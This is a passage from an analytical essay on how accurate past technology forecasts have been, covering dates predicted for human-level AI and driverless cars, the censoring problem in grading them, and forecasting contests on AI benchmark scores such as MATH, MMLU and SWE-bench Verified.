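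Karnofsky is right that Asimov's record makes it hard to dismiss all long-range prediction as guesswork. But he concedes there is no clear benchmark for a good score, so his rating of "fine" and Luu's low grades both depend partly on how difficult the reader thinks the predictions were.

### Which way the errors ran

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time until an event as to underestimate it. Taken at face value, this means the long-range forecasts in their study were very inaccurate but not biased. A low success rate therefore does not show that forecasts are optimistic.

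That balance may understate how optimistic the forecasts were. If the comparison covers only events that occurred, it leaves out the forecasts that were most clearly too early, those whose events had still not happened. And if Fye's team reworded forecasts as Mullins later did, they would have counted some predictions about things that already existed as too pessimistic.

Kott and Perconti's average cannot show whether the forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic, because some of them say that a technology will *not* be available. One source said this about laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft's laser to be able to destroy other aircraft. These forecasts cannot both be right, and the error would be pessimistic if the first is wrong but optimistic if the second is. The study also ignores technologies that appeared without being predicted,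 where pessimism would be easiest to find. Arb's scores for the three novelists likewise show how often they were right, but not whether their errors were optimistic or pessimistic.

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were optimistic. If they really gave each of the 100 forecasts a chance above 83%, at most 17 or so should have failed, but about 55 did. The direction of the misses is not evidence of optimism, because an innovation forecast to arrive by 2000 can miss only by arriving late or never.

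Kurzweil's misses also clearly tend to be too optimistic. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, so his predicted date had slipped 18 years in 15 years. Even Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record "too aggressive overall". *Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar impression of futurists in general, that they are fairly accurate about what will be feasible but often predict it too early.

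The most lopsided record is for cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells. Rethink Priorities' *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* draws on 273 public predictions, most of them from the companies and a handful of researchers. According to an update in the same article, 90 of these had come due by January 2022. Ten were right, and the other 80 all overestimated how much cultured meat would be on sale.

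However, those 90 predictions have the earliest dates, and the other 183 could still prove right or too cautious. People who think a technology is hopeless seldom publish a date for it, while a company looking for investors has good reason to publish an early one. The record is therefore strong evidence about company announcements but much weaker evidence about what well-informed people expected.

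Forecasters who try to correct for excessive optimism can end up too pessimistic. In 2022, Rethink Priorities published its own, much more pessimistic forecast for cultured meat. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* reports that two outside evaluators think the forecast probably underestimated the technology, partly because of a units error and the small number of forecasters.

There is a good case for assuming a later date than the one a company announces for a launch or a futurist predicts. For ordinary technical forecasts, Fye's results support putting a much wider range around the predicted date, but not making the date later.

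## Dates given for human-level AI and driverless cars

Researchers have predicted machines as intelligent as people since the 1950s, and the early dates passed without such machines. Companies made similar promises about driverless cars, and some of those can now be checked against services that carry passengers. The two sets of forecasts have to be assessed differently because bias is much harder to measure for human-level AI, which has not arrived yet.

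### The early promises

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the forecast. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

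In 2016 Muehlhauser traced these quotations to their sources to see whether past hype is a reason to discount today's forecasts. He concluded that people often exaggerate how much hype there was. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. This defence only partly works, because a person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine could do better, as long as the machine is worth even more elsewhere. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong.

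The most extreme quotation, which may be invented, comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article. It reported Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, and a colleague said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

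Between 1962 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his date for advanced AI by 16 years. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and Muehlhauser thinks the sceptics may have had less reason to write about the question.

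He found only one period of hype about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. A search for published predictions found only three that individuals made between 1971 and 1992. The argument that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines and failed to deliver them is therefore based largely on one generation of researchers.

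Muehlhauser was more impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1965 criticized the methods behind the early optimism. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. If so, a careful reader could have found reasons for doubt in those methods before any of the predicted dates had passed.

### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They took 95 dated predictions from a collection commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of AI, and reduced each to a single date. That date was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). They concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when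 AI would arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts depended on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had apparently used described how people reached their predictions, not who they were. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

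AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's correction, removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. It sorted the forecasters by field, separating researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can handle most intellectual tasks) from other AI researchers. The median dates below come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, and the percentages come from a new analysis by Armstrong in Grace's article.

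| Forecasters | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share naming a date 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although some are tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" after 2000. About 20 years is a common answer, but only 36% of all the predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead.

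Forecasts that always put human-level AI the same number of years away would not prove that the forecasters were ignoring the evidence. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year. She will expect an even chance of it arriving within 20 years. If it has not arrived ten years later and she has learned nothing new about the yearly chance, she should still say 20 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the more general point that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed.

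The differences between groups suggest selection effects. People who expect quick progress are more likely to choose a career in AI, and a prediction of AI in ten years is more likely to reach a newspaper than one of AI in a century. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that the first effect makes the median date about two decades too early in the most optimistic groups, and that the second adds less than a decade of bias. AI Impacts made a rough check on the second effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the overall difference was on the order of ten years.

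These sizes are educated guesses. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they are optimists or because they know something that other researchers don't, and the gap between the groups is the same either way. Forecasters' ages had almost no correlation with how far away they thought AI was, so there was no support for the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

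### Why every graded prediction was too early

Because of censoring, every date for human-level AI that anyone can grade so far has been too early. A small example shows how little we can learn from such a record. Suppose that in each of four years, one expert predicts human-level AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30.

| Year of prediction | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
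|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
| 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |
| 2010 | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |

As of late 2026, six of the twelve dates have passed. If human-level AI has not arrived, all six were too early.

Now suppose it arrives in 2028. All six pending predictions would be too late, but the average of the twelve dates, 2025, would be only three years too early, so the experts as a group would have had hardly any bias. If it arrives in 2060 instead, all twelve predictions would be too early, by an average of 35 years. The record in 2026 is the same in both cases, with six predictions graded and all six wrong, so it cannot show whether the pending dates are optimistic.

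The failed predictions also had shorter horizons than the pending ones, averaging 17 years compared with 23, because short-range predictions come due first. This undermines another argument in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. They found that the 15 failed predictions in their collection had much the same range of horizons as the whole set, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors. As AI Impacts pointed out, failed predictions should have shorter horizons if forecasters have behaved the same way throughout. A close match suggests that the newer forecasters behaved differently.

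Grading complete groups of predictions partly solves the problem. In the example, all three predictions from 1990 have come due, so that group was optimistic whatever happens next. A similar approach works for the 1972 survey, in which about 59% of respondents expected human-level computers within 50 years. If no such computer existed by 2022, more than half of the respondents were too early, so the median forecast was optimistic even though the most distant answers cannot yet be graded.

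That survey is a better test than a list of famous failures, but it is only one survey, from half a century ago. The early AI scientists in the MIRI collection were also unusually optimistic. The median prediction in the collection was for 30 years ahead, and all six predictions made before 1980 were for less than that. AI Impacts puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%. Neither result shows that people who give dates today share the bias.

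### How the dates have moved

In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the predicted date for "high-level machine intelligence" has moved earlier. If AI were always the same distance away, the date would move a year later every year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines the term as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024.

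The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The biggest change, of 12 years, came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. Unless later researchers overreacted to recent progress, those who answered in 2016 were too pessimistic. The change in forecasts does not prove that they were, because forecasters can overcorrect, as some did with wind power.

The wording of the question changes the forecast more than all eight years of revisions did. When the same survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. It has shrunk, however, as the date for all occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey,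 according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

Researchers also have to combine survey answers, each giving a few years and probabilities, into a single curve, and the result depends on the method they use. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) therefore suggests reporting a range, from a 20% chance of human-level performance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

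Forecasts also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts invited authors from six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% answered, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply by 2030. Many of them had worked in AI for five years or less. The group's median was 12 years earlier than AI Impacts', though the two definitions were nearly the same.

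Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, asks about specific tests instead. Its "first general AI system" must, among other things, assemble a model car and pass a long conversation test with judges who try to expose it as a machine. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the median date was 2062 in 2020. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives a median of 2040 for October 2022. The median had fallen to about 2031 by the end of 2024, then moved slightly later, to October 2032 in Metaculus's list of questions in July 2026.

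Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which does not require a robot. The median forecast barely changed over nearly four years of rapid progress, from 2028 in October 2022 to August 2028 in July 2026, so the expected wait fell from about six years to two.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, used a more demanding definition in its spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with proven records on mostly short-range questions. Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then, which, combined with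 the 2050 median, implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

| Forecast | What the AI has to do | Earlier median | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (2016) | 2042 (December 2024) |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Be able to take over every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2098 (December 2024) |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass a fixed set of tests, including a robotic one | 2062 (2020) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
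| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | | 2050 (spring 2026), if before 2100 |

Even the same people give very different dates for different definitions. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, and experts 2046, for "advanced AI", a system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation and the computer game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Afterwards, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, or would transform the economy just as deeply. Some answers were also hard to reconcile. About 26% of the superforecasters thought AGI was at least as likely as not by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

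Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. If they are right, many predictions that still look pending were too pessimistic. The sample is small, but it shows that people could still disagree about what counts as AGI after it arrives.

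### Driverless cars: the first service and the millionth car

Forecasts about driverless cars partly avoid the censoring problem, because companies now run these cars without anyone at the wheel. Nearly all the best-known promises were too optimistic.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people will be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
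| Ford, 2016: driverless cars in large numbers for ride services by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: a large-scale taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, on a small scale; General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

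Brin's forecast was the most accurate. The first public service took eight years instead of five, an overrun ratio of 1.6. In April 2019, Musk promised a million cars by the end of 2020, about 20 months later. Even a small supervised service took 74 months, a ratio of 3.7, which understates the error because the service was so much smaller than the one he had promised. In 2016 he had also said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen.

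Launching a first working service is a much easier target to meet than running a large one. In 2018 Waymo announced plans to add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. In February 2026, almost eight years later, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is about 57,000 a day, or 6% of the trips it had said those cars could make. "Up to" makes the 2018 figure a ceiling and not quite a forecast, but investors could easily have read it as a forecast.

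Whether "driverless cars by 2020" was correct depends on what it meant. If it meant that a member of the public somewhere could hail a car with no driver, it came true in October 2020. If it meant that most people in a large country could do so, it was wrong by more than five years, and the final error is still unknown. The best-known forecasts of human-level AI are mostly about when something first becomes possible, not when it becomes widespread. AI Impacts, for example, asks when machines *could* do every task, and employers would take further time to adopt them.

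As with cultured meat, most of these dates came from companies promoting a product, so they are little evidence of what engineers without a commercial stake expected.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, thought the public expected too much from driverless cars. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

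Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. This held up well, as Cruise's paid service in San Francisco began in June 2022 and at first ran only at night. He was also right to doubt General Motors' plan for 2019.

Brooks said that a service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within a limited part of a major city would arrive no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, and on a plain reading it fits that description, which would make Brooks too pessimistic by more than seven years. He has objected to calling such cars fully driverless because they still rely on remote staff when they get stuck. That is a fair point about the technology, but passengers can already do what the forecast described.

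Brooks's method creates the reverse of the censoring problem. A prediction that something will not happen before 2032 can be wrong only if it happens sooner, so his list would show no optimistic errors even if driverless taxis had never arrived. A fair test of bias needs a central date from each forecaster, such as the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

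## AI benchmark scores: forecasters mostly expected too little

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores are easier to judge than forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Researchers can check a forecast of next June's best score that June, whatever happens, and may find it too high or too low. In most forecasting exercises so far, scores rose faster than people expected, so the forecasts were pessimistic.

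### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a central estimate and probabilities for a range of scores. Two of the benchmarks tested language models, MATH with problems from maths competitions and MMLU with multiple-choice exam questions from secondary-school to postgraduate level. Of the other two, one tested how well a system recognises videos and the other how well it recognises images altered to fool it.

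Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts with the first results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The forecasters had expected the MATH score to reach 52% in June 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast. Steinhardt had found even that 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

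The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecast came due. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly optimistic. But scores on a new benchmark can jump like this, and the forecasters gave a jump almost no chance. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

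The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 a question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which worked without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 MATH score would be above 50.3%, and an AI system reached that score four years early.

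In the summer of 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he was slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU, but both results were well within his range. The crowd on Metaculus did a little better than he did.

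The Hypermind forecasters got MATH roughly right this time but were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

It is hard to conclude more than that from two questions. Even the direction of Steinhardt's small error on MATH depends on a contest rule. One system scored about ten points higher than the official result, but its developers had trained it on data the rules did not allow. Had that score counted, his forecast would probably have been too low.

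Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because companies know their scores before they publish them. One participant skipped the MMLU question because he had known the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 for months before the public did. Some of the apparent failure to predict progress therefore comes from forecasters not knowing about results that companies already had.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

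The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of the four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
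| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than the forecasters expected in all four cases. How surprising this is depends on how closely the outcomes are linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 by the experts'. They are clearly not independent, because a better language model helps with all of them. But the chance of all four cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters were badly wrong, while the experts may have been only somewhat too pessimistic.

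The experts may also have done better partly because they followed the news. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to the superforecasters not foreseeing the jump to 50% that summer, and thinks the experts may simply have heard about it in time.

Forecasters may also have been too pessimistic because they underestimated how much AI companies would spend. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and other participants by 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's estimates were 34% to 91%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, and 34% multiplies it by 4.3. Energy modellers similarly underestimated solar installations.

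### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The tournament's forecasts for climate technology were much too optimistic. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50, which was 1.7 and 2.1 times the forecasts. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide straight out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

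General pessimism about technology therefore cannot explain why the AI forecasts were too low. If every forecaster had assumed faster technological progress, the AI forecasts would have improved, but the climate forecasts would have become even worse.

The experts expected more progress in both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts' better record could therefore reflect enthusiasm for their own field, which may also have misled the climate experts. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate.

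The two kinds of question also differ because one company can raise a benchmark score by training one better system, whereas capturing half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide requires companies to finance, build and run a lot of equipment. The carbon capture forecasts are more like a promise of a million driverless taxis than a promise of the first one.

### Why simple trends did as well

Individual participants did no better than two very simple methods: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

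Assuming no change works very well on such questions, partly through luck, because a short record can easily contain none of the unlikely events. Suppose twenty independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case the no-change rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecaster who correctly gave each event 5% scores 0.0025. If one event does happen, the forecaster does better, with an average score of 0.0475 against the rule's 0.05.

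The tie is therefore weak evidence about AI forecasts. In June 2022 the no-change rule would have predicted about 7% on MATH, which was less accurate than the Hypermind forecasters' prediction. Forecasters could hardly have extended a trend either, because MATH was new and few systems had been tested on it.

Trends are more useful when the data series is longer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) points out that AI performance had improved quite regularly in computer vision, games and solving a standard type of logic problem, and suggests that experts could use such trends in their predictions. But scores on benchmarks with long records are often close to the maximum, and the interesting benchmarks tend to be new.

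### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through its monthly AI newsletter and the social network X. They were the keen group that expected human-level AI much earlier than the respondents to AI Impacts' survey did. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
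|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a standard that human experts set. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was somewhat too high, and the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so that forecast was also clearly too low.

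Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had not looked at how fast scores were already rising. Others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because a system that is good at these tasks looks dangerous.

Respondents expected companies to work especially hard on SWE-bench Verified, which the companies liked to advertise. Epoch AI was puzzled that the score did not end up nearer 90%, and doubted that faulty questions were the reason, since other analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% were faulty. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 makes faulty questions a more likely explanation. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The forecasters may therefore have overestimated the quality of the benchmark more than the abilities of the systems.

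The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the final result by chance. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement predicted scores well below the final result, and those who answered afterwards predicted scores somewhat above it.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks did contain it, which is nearly perfect calibration. But far fewer people gave ranges than gave forecasts, and those who gave ranges may have been more careful.

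The forecasters did worse on questions about AI in the wider world. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. That is not much evidence of bias, because forecasters with these beliefs would have expected all three ratings to rise about 12% of the time even if the ratings were independent.

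The largest error was in forecasting revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains around half of the error, measured as a ratio. The rest came from underestimating growth, even though respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

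Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Metaculus by type of question

Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of a forecasting contest with cash prizes, which it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The forecasts on those questions showed no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. They may also have been slightly too optimistic about economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies.

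These errors cancelled out in the total, so someone who looked only at the overall result would have concluded that the forecasts needed no correction. The contrast is less useful as evidence that benchmarks outpace everything else in AI, because some of the questions on computing power were about supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends on conference deadlines.

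The forecasters were also overconfident when they were too optimistic. In those cases, the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th percentile and their median. If they had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the two four times as often as below the 10th percentile. Forecasts about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those less than a year ahead.

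Metaculus forecasts on AI are better than guessing, but how much better depends on the questions. A critic used a small set of questions to argue that the forecasts were close to chance. Metaculus then reviewed a larger set of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and reported a Brier score of 0.207. Its forecasts of quantities did better. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reported on an earlier contest, which Metaculus ran with the AI Index from December 2018 to December 2019. The average score was 0.146 on the questions resolved by then, but the lower score may only mean that the questions were easier. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021) found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias.

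### Forecasts already overtaken in 2026

More recent forecasts have also tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast AI performance on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that when the benchmark was introduced, the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarterly set of problems after the survey closed, and treats this as another case of experts underestimating benchmark progress. The panel disagreed widely, though, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

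Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, made predictions for 2026 in mid-January. One was about the software task horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with 50% success. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this prediction already looked clearly too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later she thought this prediction had failed too, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous.

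Forecasts about the AI business can still be too early. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, which grades the yearly report's forecasts for the following twelve months, attributes its misses mostly to timing. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The report marked that prediction wrong a year later, but it has since come true. As with Kahn and Wiener's innovations, a prediction that something will happen by a given date can miss only by coming true late or never.

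### How much the record can prove

These exercises provide fewer independent results than their number suggests, because MATH and MMLU were in both rounds of Steinhardt's contest and in the 2022 tournament. Much of the evidence that forecasters were too pessimistic comes from counting the very fast improvement of language models after 2021 several times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

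Most of the forecasts also looked only one to three years ahead, so we can't tell from them whether forecasts about AI in 2040 will be too pessimistic. Short-term accuracy doesn't seem to indicate who will be right later. In the 2022 tournament, it had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030.

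Researchers tend to build benchmarks for abilities they hope AI will soon have, so progress on them is probably faster than progress in general. That alone doesn't explain why forecasts were too low, since forecasters knew which benchmarks they were predicting, but it does mean their errors may not carry over to other abilities. In Steinhardt's first round, only the forecast for altered images, a test of reliability, was too high. He worried that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its safety, though one benchmark is weak evidence of that.

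Companies also train their systems to do well on particular benchmarks. Some have staff whose job is to raise the score on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Sarma and colleagues say that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Forecasters can allow for all this, so it doesn't excuse a low forecast. But a score that beats the forecast because of such training does not show that the system is more capable than forecasters expected.

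A less obvious source of pessimism is that these questions are about the best score by any system. Suppose ten companies' scores vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of five points. The best score will typically be about eight points above that average. A forecaster who predicts the average correctly, but forgets that the question is about the best system, will almost always guess too low.

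### High scores and useful work

A system can also get a high score without having the ability that people associate with the test. Many OSWorld tasks do not require a system to use a screen the way a person would, and systems can sometimes guess the answer to a FrontierMath problem from an informal argument without being able to prove it. OSWorld's creators also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so old and new scores are hard to compare.

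RE-Bench comes closer to real work, but Epoch AI notes that its tasks are much tidier than real AI research. They give quick feedback and rarely require several things to happen at once, whereas researchers at a company must work with millions of lines of existing code. A system that matches human experts on RE-Bench therefore may not be able to do their jobs.

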